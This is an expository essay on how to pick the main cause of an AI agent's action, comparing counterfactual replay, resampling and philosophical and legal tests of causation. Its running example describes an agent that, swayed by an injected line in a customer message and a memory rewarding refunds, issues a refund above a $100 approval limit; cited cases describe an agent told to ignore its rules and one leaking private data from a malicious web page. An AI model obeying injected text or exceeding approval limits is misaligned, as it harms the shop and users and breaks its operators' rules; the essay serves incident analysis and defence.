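# What counts as the principal reason for an AI agent's multi-step action

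## The problem of choosing one reason among many

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works on a task over many steps. It reads instructions, writes out reasoning, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the results, and continues until it finishes or gives up. When an agent does something harmful or odd, people ask why, and most of them want a short answer. Developers need to know what to fix, and a court may need a single factor to support a finding of fault. The phrase "principal reason" also appears in US credit law.

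The principal reason for an action is the contributing factor that someone picks out as the main answer to why the agent acted. ("Principal" here means "main", not the party on whose behalf an agent acts.) A multi-step action has many contributing factors, and several of them are usually true answers to the question "why did it do that?". Philosophers faced the same problem of choosing one cause among many long before AI agents existed, and some of them doubted that any principle governs the choice.

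### What a trajectory contains

Each run of an agent produces a trajectory, the ordered sequence of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls, results and actions. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, divide a trajectory into components of five types: user messages, the agent's thoughts, its tool calls, the observations that come back, and memories that it retrieves from storage. At step *t* the model works from the whole history so far,

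H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t),

where each *o* is something the agent received and each *a* is something it produced. The model then draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this history, so two draws from the same history can differ. Written reasoning counts among the *a*'s. A sentence of reasoning is therefore an effect of what came before it and a possible cause of what comes after.

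To explain a model's single prediction, one can ask which features of the input influenced the output. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) says that for an agent, the question becomes why it took this action now, given its memory, its tools and the alternatives open to it. The paper adds that the reasoning in a trajectory is the agent's own report and can differ from what drove its behaviour, especially when tool results or retrieved material dominate later decisions.

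Much of what shapes an action lies outside the trajectory. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, the code that connects the model to its tools), contextual factors (the task, tools and information in a particular deployment) and cognitive errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. In the paper's example, malicious text on a web page leads an agent to send a user's private data to a stranger. Poor input filtering and the web page both explain the leak, but they suggest different repairs to different people. One person can improve the filter, and another can keep the agent away from such sites.

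An investigator may not even see the whole trajectory, because the audit log (the stored record of a run) can leave out part of what happened. Public databases of AI incidents contain even less. Ezell and colleagues observe that these databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually omit sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning.

### A refund without approval

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer its customers. Shop policy requires a manager's approval for any refund above $100. A customer writes about order A-17, and the agent issues a $240 refund without approval. The customer's message contained an injected line, I, demanding a refund. An injected line is text that someone plants in the hope that an agent will treat it as an instruction. The agent had also retrieved a memory, M, that refunds earn high ratings. Its stated reason, meaning what an agent writes during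 or after a run as its reason for acting, was that the customer was upset. The refund tool did not enforce the $100 limit.

Order A-17 is an invented case, but it combines an injected line and a memory that resemble those in two cases from the research literature. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, issues it and sends the customer a polite confirmation. Shah calls it a category error to blame the step that called the refund tool, since the call followed mechanically from a decision one step earlier. Qian and colleagues describe an agent that receives only a question about a delayed shipment but issues a refund anyway. That run contains no error message, and their method traces the refund to a memory of earlier refunds with high scores.

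A candidate factor is anything that someone could name as the reason for an action. Someone could say that the agent issued the refund because the message told it to, because earlier refunds had been well received, because the customer was upset, or because nothing stopped it. A person could give several of these reasons at once without contradiction.

### Three things called a reason

Some of the disagreement over such a case comes from the word "reason", which covers three things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates them with the example of Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Even if infidelity could favour murder, Desdemona is faithful, so Othello has no normative reason, that is, no consideration that would help to justify killing her. His motivating reason, the consideration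 in light of which he acts, is her supposed infidelity. The explanatory reason for the killing is the fact that he believes she has been unfaithful. Explanatory reasons can include facts that neither favour an action nor motivate the person who performs it.

In the refund case, a manager's approval would have justified paying out $240, but the agent had none. The customer's distress might count in favour of a refund without justifying skipping the approval. The missing check in the tool helps explain how the payment went through, but nothing in the case suggests that the agent took the missing check into account.

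It is harder to tell which reason the agent acted on. It could have acted on the customer's distress, the prospect of a good rating, or what looked like an instruction, and it could have been aware of any of these without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who vacuums early in the morning and has two reasons to do so, having no time later and enjoying annoying an inconsiderate neighbour, but who may act on only one of them. The acting reason is the goal or belief that moved the agent, whether or not the agent stated it. This definition is somewhat wider than the encyclopedia's "motivating reason", which excludes goals and desires, and closer to Donald Davidson's "primary reason", which combines a desire with a belief. Whether a language model has goals and beliefs in anything like the human sense is also disputed.

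### Mill's and Lewis's selection problem

Even if everyone agrees to talk only about causes, they still have to choose among them. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this problem in *A System of Logic* (1843), in the chapter *Of the Law of Universal Causation*. A person eats a certain dish and dies. People call the dish the cause, but it killed only in combination with the person's constitution, health and perhaps even the state of the air. Mill held that the cause, strictly speaking, is "the sum total of the conditions, positive and negative taken together", and that nobody has a philosophical right to call one condition alone the cause.

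In practice, everybody singles out one condition as the cause, in a manner that Mill found "capricious". Often they choose the condition that came last. When a man slips on a ladder and falls to his death, people mention the slip and not his weight, though the fall needed both. At other times they choose a condition for a practical purpose. When a chairman's casting vote carries a measure, people may call him the cause of everything that follows because they want to stress his responsibility, although his vote contributed no more than any other vote in favour. People even choose absences. They say that an army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post, though his absence only removed something that would have prevented the surprise and did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep.

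Order A-17 has counterparts to these. The call to the refund tool came last. The unenforced limit is like the sentinel's absence from his post. It is also a standing state of the system, and people tend to pass over such states in favour of an event, such as the arrival of a message.

Mill's examples suggest that the selection is less arbitrary than caprice. By his own account it follows "the purpose of our immediate discourse", and some answers serve a given purpose better than others. A commander who wants to protect the camp tomorrow benefits from hearing about the sentinel. Mill's case for treating the conditions as equals also relies on every one of them having been indispensable. That may be true of the dish and the constitution, but it fits less well with a language model that samples its actions, because a factor can make an action more likely without being necessary for it. One can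 then sensibly ask whether one factor raised the chance more than another.

David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) covers the selection of one cause among many in a few lines. Lewis notes that we speak of "the" cause, or of the "decisive" or "real" or "principal" one, and that we may select the abnormal causes, those under human control, those we deem good or bad, or just those we want to talk about. He had nothing to say about these "principles of invidious discrimination", because he wanted to know what makes something one of the causes at all. He was limiting the scope of his theory and did not argue that selection is illegitimate. In a footnote, he pointed to a discussion of causal selection by Morton White that would mostly meet his needs. But an investigator who applies only Lewis's theory to order A-17 will have a list of causes and no way to rank them.

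### Causal models and interventions

Even listing the possible reasons for an action requires a way to work out what would have happened without each one. The usual tool is a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, this framework now dominates discussions of both general causal claims and the causes of single events.

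The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains it with a gas grill:

Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected (1), the knob on high (3), the igniter pressed (1) and meat on the grill (1), the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the mechanism as it is. Intervening on the flame means replacing the second equation with Flame = 1. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changes pass only from causes to effects. Observing a low flame on a working grill lets someone infer that the gas is low, but setting the flame low does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out that any suitable process from outside the system can be an intervention,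 whether or not a human carries it out.

Whoever builds such a model chooses which factors can count as causes. The grill's equations have no variable for oxygen because the modeler assumes there is enough of it. Someone who models the refund with variables only for the injected line, the memory and the tool likewise treats the language model's training as fixed background, so no account of the principal reason applied to that model can identify training as the reason.

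Agents suit this treatment better than most things, since an investigator can run a program again. Counterfactual replay means re-running a recorded trajectory from a chosen step with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes. Shah treats the whole run as a structural causal model and allows five operations at a step: force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, swap the language model, or resample, which means drawing the step again from the same model in the same context. *ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a strict check. Its software first re-executes every recorded action and confirms that each observation comes back identical to the last byte, and only then replaces an action and lets the agent continue. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) writes the quantity that such methods estimate as

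ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ[e → ∅]),

the score U of the actual trajectory τ minus its score after the investigator deletes or neutralises the event *e* and runs the rest again.

A single replay is weak evidence, because the agent might have acted differently on another run even if nothing had changed. Shah notes that the outputs of commercially hosted models vary even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests. Investigators therefore replay many times and report percentages.

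### The figures for order A-17

Suppose an investigator replays the refund run many times under five conditions and gets these results. The figures, like the rest of the case, are invented.

| Condition in the replays | Runs in which the agent issues the refund |
|---|---|
| Neither I (injected line) nor M (memory) | 5% |
| I alone | 85% |
| M alone | 80% |
| Both I and M, as in the actual run | 90% |
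| The tool enforces the $100 limit | 0% |

Two equations reproduce the table. Let I and M equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let Limit equal 1 when the tool enforces the policy:

Attempt = 1 with probability p(I, M), and otherwise 0

Refund = Attempt × (1 − Limit)

Here p(0,0) = 0.05, p(1,0) = 0.85, p(0,1) = 0.80 and p(1,1) = 0.90. In the actual run, I = 1, M = 1 and Limit = 0, and the agent issued the refund. No variable represents whether the customer was upset, and the replays never changed this, so the figures give no information about the agent's stated reason.

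Two people can accept every number in the table and still name different principal reasons, because they choose by different rules. Six accounts of how to choose have serious support. On the counterfactual account, the principal reason is the factor without which the agent would have acted otherwise. On the necessity account, it is the factor the outcome required, and defenders have to settle whether that means required in all circumstances or only within some set of conditions that was enough to bring the outcome about. The contrastive account explains why the agent did one thing rather than another, so the principal reason can change with the alternative. Attribution methods score each candidate factor for its share in the outcome and name the one with the highest score. The norm-based account uses the first item on Lewis's list, the abnormal, and identifies the principal reason as the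 factor that departed from what people expected or what a rule required. On the last account, the principal reason is the one the agent acted on, which may differ from what the agent wrote.

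## The counterfactual account: the factor that made the difference

On the counterfactual account, the principal reason is the factor that, if changed, would have changed the outcome most. This idea builds on a philosophical theory of causes, but ranking causes by how much they affect the outcome goes beyond that theory.

### Difference-making in Lewis and Woodward

Lewis wrote that "we think of a cause as something that makes a difference" from what would have happened without it. He defined one event as causally dependent on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. To judge what would have happened, Lewis looks at the possible worlds most like ours in which the supposed cause is missing. History in those worlds normally matches ours until just before the cause, when a small violation of natural law prevents it, and events then follow the usual laws.

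Counterfactual replay similarly keeps the record before the changed step fixed. Lewis also refuses to reason backwards from effects to causes. If a barometer had shown a higher reading, it would have been wrong, and the air pressure would have been the same. Likewise, an investigator who changes an agent's written reasoning at step five leaves the customer's message at step one unchanged.

Lewis's 1973 theory assumes determinism, so one event either depends on another or does not, and causes can't be ranked by how much the effect depends on them. Lewis later extended the theory to chance. In an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bomb explodes if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes, and someone turns a dial that makes this more likely. If the bomb explodes, turning the dial is a cause even though the bomb might have exploded anyway, because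 the chance would have been much lower without it. The same test suits an agent that samples its actions, and an investigator can compare how much each factor changes the probability of an action.

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionism provides a way to measure such shifts. On this view causes are handles for changing their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the causal effect on Y of changing X from x to x′, in circumstances B, as

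Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B),

that is, the value of Y if an intervention set X to x, minus its value if an intervention set X to x′. Where chance is involved, expected values take the place of Y.

Woodward also restricts what counts as an intervention on X. It must take over X completely from X's usual causes and leave Y's other causes as they were. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as giving patients a pill does when the act itself makes them feel better. It also must not share a cause with Y that bypasses X. These rules are easy to break. Replacing an injected line with the words "content removed for security" removes the line but may also make the agent more cautious. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, list a better control, inert text of the same length.

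The best argument for ranking factors by causal effect is that the ranking helps with repair. Someone who wants to prevent the next unauthorised refund needs to know how much changing a factor would lower the refund rate, which is what its causal effect measures. Under other accounts, a different factor may seem more important, but the person making the repair would still have to check whether changing it helps. Two engineers who disagree about a factor's effect can also test it by running the replays.

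Reading transcripts is a poor substitute. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark, Who&When, on which the best automated judge found the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time. Newer models may do better, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise an objection that applies however good the judge is. A finished transcript does not show whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside failures. In a collection of 24,000 runs built to test agents against attacks, they found that the malicious content arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify. But the designers had put it there in 84.6% of all the classified test cases, so the high share is not evidence that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data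 showed no clear effect in either direction.

### Resampling a step

Each of the five interventions in Shah's Causal Agent Replay software suits a different question about order A-17. Editing the history can remove the injected line. Replacing a tool's result can show the agent an order that was never late. Forcing an action can make the agent ask for approval. Swapping the model shows whether a different one would have paid. Resampling makes the agent decide again with the same information.

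After any intervention, the software runs the agent many times from that point. A user-supplied function scores each finished run from 0 to 1, for instance 1 for an unauthorised refund. The result is a distribution of outcomes with a margin of error.

The software looks for the responsible step by resampling each step in turn. It keeps all earlier steps as recorded, redraws the step in question, lets the agent continue, and compares the share of bad outcomes with what actually happened. Every later step is also redrawn, so the difference may not measure only how much the outcome depended on that step.

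Suppose the agent handling order A-17 looked up the order, decided on a refund, and then called the refund tool, which it always does after deciding on a refund. If an investigator resamples the decision, the agent refuses in 10% of replays. If the investigator resamples the lookup instead, the agent must then decide again, so it also refuses in 10% of replays. The lookup therefore appears to matter as much as the decision, even if it returned the same result every time.

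Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last step at which a fresh decision could have rescued the run. In order A-17, the rule selects the decision, because resampling the call to the refund tool changes nothing. It also selects the decision for Shah's own refund agent, and in an artificial three-step model it selected the middle step, where Shah had placed the cause.

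That evidence is thin because, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, Shah validated the method on only two synthetic models. Another weakness is that the rule depends on whether an effect is detectable, not on how large it is. More replays narrow the confidence intervals, so if the agent had a 1% chance of changing its mind just before the payment, an investigator who ran enough replays would detect it and move the point of commitment to that step.

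Correctly identifying the point of commitment only partly explains why the agent acted. It shows when the agent could last have turned back, but the injected line and the memory were both present at that moment. Separating their effects requires editing the history.

### Substituting a better step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the suspect step with a corrected one. A language model receives the step, its context and feedback about the failure, and proposes three small corrections. The step gets a Causal Responsibility Score of 1 if any of them turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

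Across four benchmarks in mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. Software executed the corrected runs only for the programming tasks. For the other tasks, a model predicted how the corrected runs would end, so 354 of the 555 repairs are based on predictions. These predictions may be good enough for generating training examples, one of the method's purposes, but they are weaker evidence about what caused a particular failure.

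Resampling measures whether the same agent might have chosen differently, while substitution tests whether a better choice would have made the run succeed. The two can give opposite results. If an agent obeys an injected instruction every time, resampling its decision never changes the action, so the measured effect is zero, but substituting a correct decision would prevent the refund and score 1. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) recommends reporting how often resampling produced a different action, because if it never did, a zero is "the absence of a measurement".

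Substitution has the reverse problem, because correcting a step can repair a run even if that step only carried out an earlier mistake. In order A-17, someone could replace the call to the refund tool with a request for a manager's approval. The call would then score 1, as the decision does, and the scores could not rank the two. Bonagiri and colleagues report that only one or two steps scored 1 in most of the repaired runs, so few steps are usually tied.

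### An inert step that scores as high as the decisive one

Mahale built an artificial chain of four steps, simple enough to solve by hand, to examine the confound that Shah identified:

a₀ = 0 or 1 with equal chance (no path to the outcome)

a₁ = 0 or 1 with equal chance (a retrieval)

a₂ = 0 or 1 with equal chance (no path to the outcome)

a₃ = a₁ if u₃ < q, and otherwise 1 − a₁ (a tool call that acts on the retrieval)

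y = w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₃ (the outcome)

Here u₃ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mahale sets q to 0.9, so the tool call follows the retrieval nine times in ten, and w to 0.5, so both count equally towards the outcome. In the recorded run the four actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, with u₃ = 0.770, which gives y = 1. The table shows how resampling each step changes the expected outcome.

| Step | Later steps draw fresh randomness | Later steps reuse the recorded randomness | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
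|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀, inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| a₂, inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh randomness, resampling a₀ makes the retrieval happen again. The new retrieval is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and on average so is the tool call, so the expected outcome is 0.5, which is 0.50 below the recorded 1. Resampling the retrieval itself gives the same result by the same calculation. Resampling a₂ or a₃ leaves the retrieval at 1 and changes only the tool call, so the expected outcome is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. Mahale proves that these ties occur on every possible run of the chain, so no effect-size threshold can separate the inert a₀ from the decisive retrieval.

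The fix is to reuse the recorded run's random numbers in later steps, a simulation technique called common random numbers. Resampling a₀ then leaves the retrieval at 1 and changes nothing. Resampling the retrieval can still change the tool call, which follows the new retrieval because u₃ = 0.770 is below 0.9. The inert steps score exactly zero, and the retrieval still scores −0.50.

A score of zero does not always mean that a step was inert. In about one run in ten, u₃ is at least 0.9 and the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. The outcome is then 0.5·a₁ + 0.5·(1 − a₁), which equals 0.5 whatever the retrieval was. The retrieval affects the outcome in two ways that cancel, so its score is exactly zero. More replays would not change this, because the zero is not due to sampling error.

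Exact cancellation requires w = 0.5, which Mahale chose as the worst case, but the problem fades only gradually as w moves away from that value. With w = 0.6 and a recorded retrieval of 1, an inverted tool call would shrink the retrieval's score from −0.50 to −0.10. An investigator looking at one such run would badly underestimate a step that usually decides the outcome.

Mahale also compared two rules for selecting the responsible step on 60 random runs of the chain. Shah's point-of-commitment rule selected the tool call every time. The other rule, which selects the step with the largest effect under the recorded randomness, selected the retrieval in 52 runs and the tool call in the other eight. Those eight agreements are about as many as one would expect from runs in which the tool call inverted the retrieval.

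Mahale seems right not to treat the disagreement as an error in Shah's rule. Point of commitment identifies where the outcome became inevitable, here the tool call. The effect under recorded randomness identifies which action made the difference, usually the retrieval. A developer deciding where to place a last check might want the tool call, while someone improving the agent's information would want the retrieval. Both can say they followed the counterfactual account, so a reader cannot tell from the account's name alone how they chose.

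### Whether a replay is a replay of the same run

Reusing randomness is harder with a language model than in a four-line chain. The model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, by comparing a random number with a list of probabilities. A slightly different context changes the probabilities, so the same random number can pick a different token. In Mahale's simulation, which used a vocabulary of 32 tokens and a change that shifted 18% of the probability, reusing the number gave the same token 41% of the time. The best possible method did so 82% of the time. The 41% depends heavily on the setup, and Mahale has not tested either method on a language model.

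The software around the model can also go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and replayed them with a fixed program in place of a language model. Restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and once the researchers restored it, all 24 matched. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed this fault. The fault did not change the final result in any case, because the program retried failed tools, but no one has yet measured whether such faults would change a language model's behaviour.

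### Direct and mediated effects

The last two columns of Mahale's table divide the retrieval's effect into direct and mediated parts. The direct effect is what remains when an investigator changes a step but holds every later action as recorded. The mediated effect is the rest, which comes from changing what the agent does next. Changing the retrieval while holding the tool call at 1 lowers the expected outcome by 0.25. The other 0.25 comes from the resulting change in the tool call.

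For a multi-step agent, this distinction can determine what to fix. If a memory misleads the agent only by prompting a bad search, someone could fix the search and leave the memory in place, but if the memory also directly affects the final decision, it would have to change. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) makes a related distinction for systems of several agents, separating an action's effect through later agents' decisions from its effect through changes in the environment.

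Pinning can force the agent into behaviour that it would rarely produce. If the retrieval changes to 0 while the tool call stays at 1, the chain is in a state that it reaches from that retrieval only one time in ten. Mahale advises reading the mediated effect as a bounded quantity in such cases. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) has a similar problem. It changes one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and replays the user's later messages unchanged, though a real user might have responded differently to the new reply.

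The share of a step's effect that passes through later steps is also an unreliable measure. Mahale describes a retrieval that supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag, so its two effects conflict. In a worked example, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. The share that passes through later steps is then four thirds. Ranking steps by this share would place a step with two conflicting effects above one that worked entirely through later steps.

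### Single removals in the refund case

Under the conditions of the actual run, the refund rate for order A-17 is 90%. Changing one factor at a time gives these differences.

| Change | Refund rate afterwards | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the injected line, I | 80% | 10 points |
| Remove the memory, M | 85% | 5 points |
| Make the tool enforce the $100 limit | 0% | 90 points |

The missing limit made much more difference than the injected line. Enforcing a limit is a good way for a shop to stop unapproved refunds, because it works whatever led the agent to attempt one. If the shop only filtered out the injected line, the agent would still pay in four runs out of five.

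But the small numbers for the injected line and the memory understate their role in the refund. Removing both lowers the refund rate by 85 points, from 90% to 5%, while the drops from removing each one alone add up to only 15 points, because each factor is a backup for the other. By Lewis's test for chancy events, the refund would depend on neither factor, because the rates after the single removals, 80% and 85%, are hardly "much less" than 90%.

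Lewis knew that backup causes are a problem for the counterfactual account. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires, and the second sees this and holds back. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, because the second would otherwise have fired. Lewis answers that one event can cause another through a chain of dependence. The bullet's flight depends on the first assassin's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet's flight, because by then the second assassin has given up.

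This answer may not apply to a language model. The memory stays in the context after the agent starts to follow the injected line, so if someone deleted the sentence in which the agent decided to pay, the memory could lead the agent to write another. Lewis declined to discuss symmetrical cases, in which two factors are equally good candidates for the cause, because he lacked firm intuitions about them. Formal theories of overdetermination, in which each factor is assessed with its backup disabled, handle these cases better.

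A defender of the counterfactual account can reply that 10 points is the right answer for anyone considering only filtering the line. That is true for a repeat of this exact run, but preventing a recurrence usually means preventing similar refunds in other conversations, and most customers' messages will contain no injected line. In those conversations, removing the memory lowers the refund rate by 75 points, from 80% to 5%. The memory had the smallest effect in the run under investigation but may matter far more in the shop's ordinary business. Woodward's definition allows for this because it defines every effect relative to circumstances B, but someone still has to choose those circumstances.

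The 90 points for the missing limit raise a separate problem, which is whether an omission can be a cause. Lewis's 1973 paper covers only events, though Lewis later made room for absences. On Woodward's view, omissions need no special provision to count as causes, so if watering a plant would have saved it, the gardener's failure to water it caused its death. Under theories that require a physical process to run from cause to effect, such omissions are not causes. An investigator who excludes omissions would name the injected line, with 10 points, as the principal reason, while one who admits them would name the missing limit.

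Counting omissions also brings in many other candidates. The rate would have fallen to zero if a second agent had blocked every refund above $100, if a manager had watched every conversation, or if the shop had given the agent no refund tool. Each of these absences, and the presence of the tool, makes the same 90-point difference as the unenforced limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same difficulty with a gardener and the Queen, who both fail to water someone's flowers. The flowers would have lived if either had watered them, yet most people blame only the gardener, who was supposed to do it.

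## The necessity account: the factor the outcome could not do without

In order A-17, the injected line and the memory back each other up, so removing either one makes little difference. The necessity account handles such cases with a weaker test. A factor passes if some set of conditions was enough to produce the refund but would not have been enough without that factor. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have each defined this idea precisely, but their definitions give different results in cases like this one.

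It is easier to compare them if we take chance out of the case. Suppose the agent always tries to pay when it reads the line or the memory:

Refund = 1 if (I = 1 or M = 1) and Limit = 0, and otherwise 0

In the actual run, I = 1, M = 1 and Limit = 0. With no limit in force, the line and the memory overdetermine the refund. Each was enough on its own, so the refund would still occur if either one were removed.

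### Mackie's INUS condition and Wright's NESS test

The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagined experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since a sprinkler in the right place would have put the fire out. But together with inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler it was enough, and the rest of that package would not have been enough without it. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and Y,

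P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y,

and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. For order A-17, A could be the injected line, X the missing limit, and Y the memory combined with the missing limit.

According to Mackie, someone who says "A caused P" often implies that A is an INUS condition of P, that A and X were present, and that no sufficient package without A was present. The injected line and the memory both fail this last requirement, because each formed a sufficient package with the missing limit, without the other. The missing limit passes because it belongs to both packages. In a similar case Mackie takes from cricket, an injured player cannot bat and a substitute then drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, and the injury led to both, so the injury caused the defeat.

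Mackie was content with this treatment of overdetermination. He thought that if two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, people hesitate to say that either one caused the death. That may be true of bullets, but the treatment does not help a shop that wants to know why its agent tried to pay, because nothing the agent read would count as a cause.

The test does better with preemption, where one factor produces the outcome and a backup would otherwise have done so. In an example Mackie takes from Michael Scriven, a man's condition at 4 p.m. guarantees a stroke at 4:55 and death at 5:00, but an unrelated heart attack at 4:50 kills him at 5:00 instead. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, it removed a necessary part of the stroke's package. That left only the heart attack's package complete, so only the heart attack caused the death.

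Richard Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, developed the NESS test for lawyers. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it was a necessary member of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Unlike Mackie's account, the test allows any number of other such sets, so both bullets caused the death, and the line, the memory and the missing limit all caused the refund. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars preferred Wright's analysis to the classic treatment by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Wright and Puppe later defended it against the "but-for" test, which checks only whether the outcome would have occurred without the factor.

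Preemption is harder for NESS than it looks. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw, his perfect aim and the bottle's position seem to guarantee a broken bottle, which would make Billy a cause. A defender can answer that Billy's set must also include an intact bottle when his rock arrived, and there wasn't one. This gives the right verdict, but the defender relied on knowing how the bottle broke to decide what belongs in the set.

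### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl put that knowledge into the equations of a structural causal model. They published a definition in 2001 and an update in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again. In every version, X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

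1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There are some other variables, W, such that if we hold W fixed and change X, the outcome does not happen.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. (Without this, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would together be a cause of a fire.)

The versions differ over the second condition. The original definition lets an investigator set W to values it did not actually have. As a safeguard, the outcome must still happen when X keeps its actual value and W has the new values, even if any of the remaining variables are returned to their actual values. The modified definition allows W to be held only at its actual values, so it needs no safeguard.

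Halpern shows the effect with a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start. Under the original definition, we can suppose that nobody dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and the match is a cause by the same argument. The modified definition doesn't allow such suppositions, so neither is a cause alone. Together they are one cause, and each is a part of it. If the wood had been so wet that the fire needed both, each would be a cause under every version. The modified definition thus distinguishes an overdetermined fire from one that needed both sources, while the original counts each source as a cause in both cases.

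For order A-17, the original definition makes the line, the memory and the missing limit three separate causes. NESS gives the same result. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) helps explain this agreement, since it gives a formal version of NESS and conditions under which that version matches the Halpern-Pearl definition. Under the modified definition, the missing limit is a cause by itself, but the line and the memory are a cause only together.

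One argument for the stricter rule is that the original definition counts things that did nothing as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Under the original definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Similarly, a security filter that scanned a harmless message would be a cause of the shop losing no money that day. Under the modified definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision.

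Both versions handle the Suzy and Billy case by adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. If we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, 0, and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar test makes Billy's throw a cause.

Someone could model the refund in the same way, with an agent that turns to the memory only when no line has already persuaded it:

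ByLine = I

ByMemory = 1 if M = 1 and ByLine = 0, and otherwise 0

Refund = 1 if (ByLine = 1 or ByMemory = 1) and Limit = 0, and otherwise 0

Removing the line while holding ByMemory at 0 now prevents the refund. Under the modified definition, the line becomes a cause by itself, and the memory is no longer part of any cause. But this model and the earlier one predict the same refunds for every combination of line, memory and limit, so replays that only switch these on and off cannot show which model is right.

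The extra variable need not describe any real order of events. Halpern adds one to the forest fire example that equals 1 when someone drops a match and there is no lightning, because the modeler cares only about whether lightning was responsible. The lightning then becomes the only cause. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers it a virtue that the verdict depends on the choice of model, because people can then argue about which model better represents the world. That is reasonable for a bottle, since a camera can record which rock hit it. But a language model processes the line and the memory in one context, and "ByMemory" may not correspond to anything observable. The company that supplied the shop's memory software could add this variable to clear its product, and whoever was responsible for filtering messages could add the opposite variable to clear themselves.

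### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the original definition into a scale. A factor that is not a cause has degree of responsibility 0. A cause has degree

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that factor. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has degree 1.

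The injected line becomes decisive after one change, removing the memory, so its degree is 1/2. The memory's degree is also 1/2. The missing limit is decisive without any other change, so its degree is 1. The verdicts in the version without chance are as follows:

| Factor | Mackie's test | NESS | Original Halpern-Pearl | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
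| Injected line, I | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause | 1/2 |
| Memory, M | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause | 1/2 |
| Missing limit | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause | 1 |

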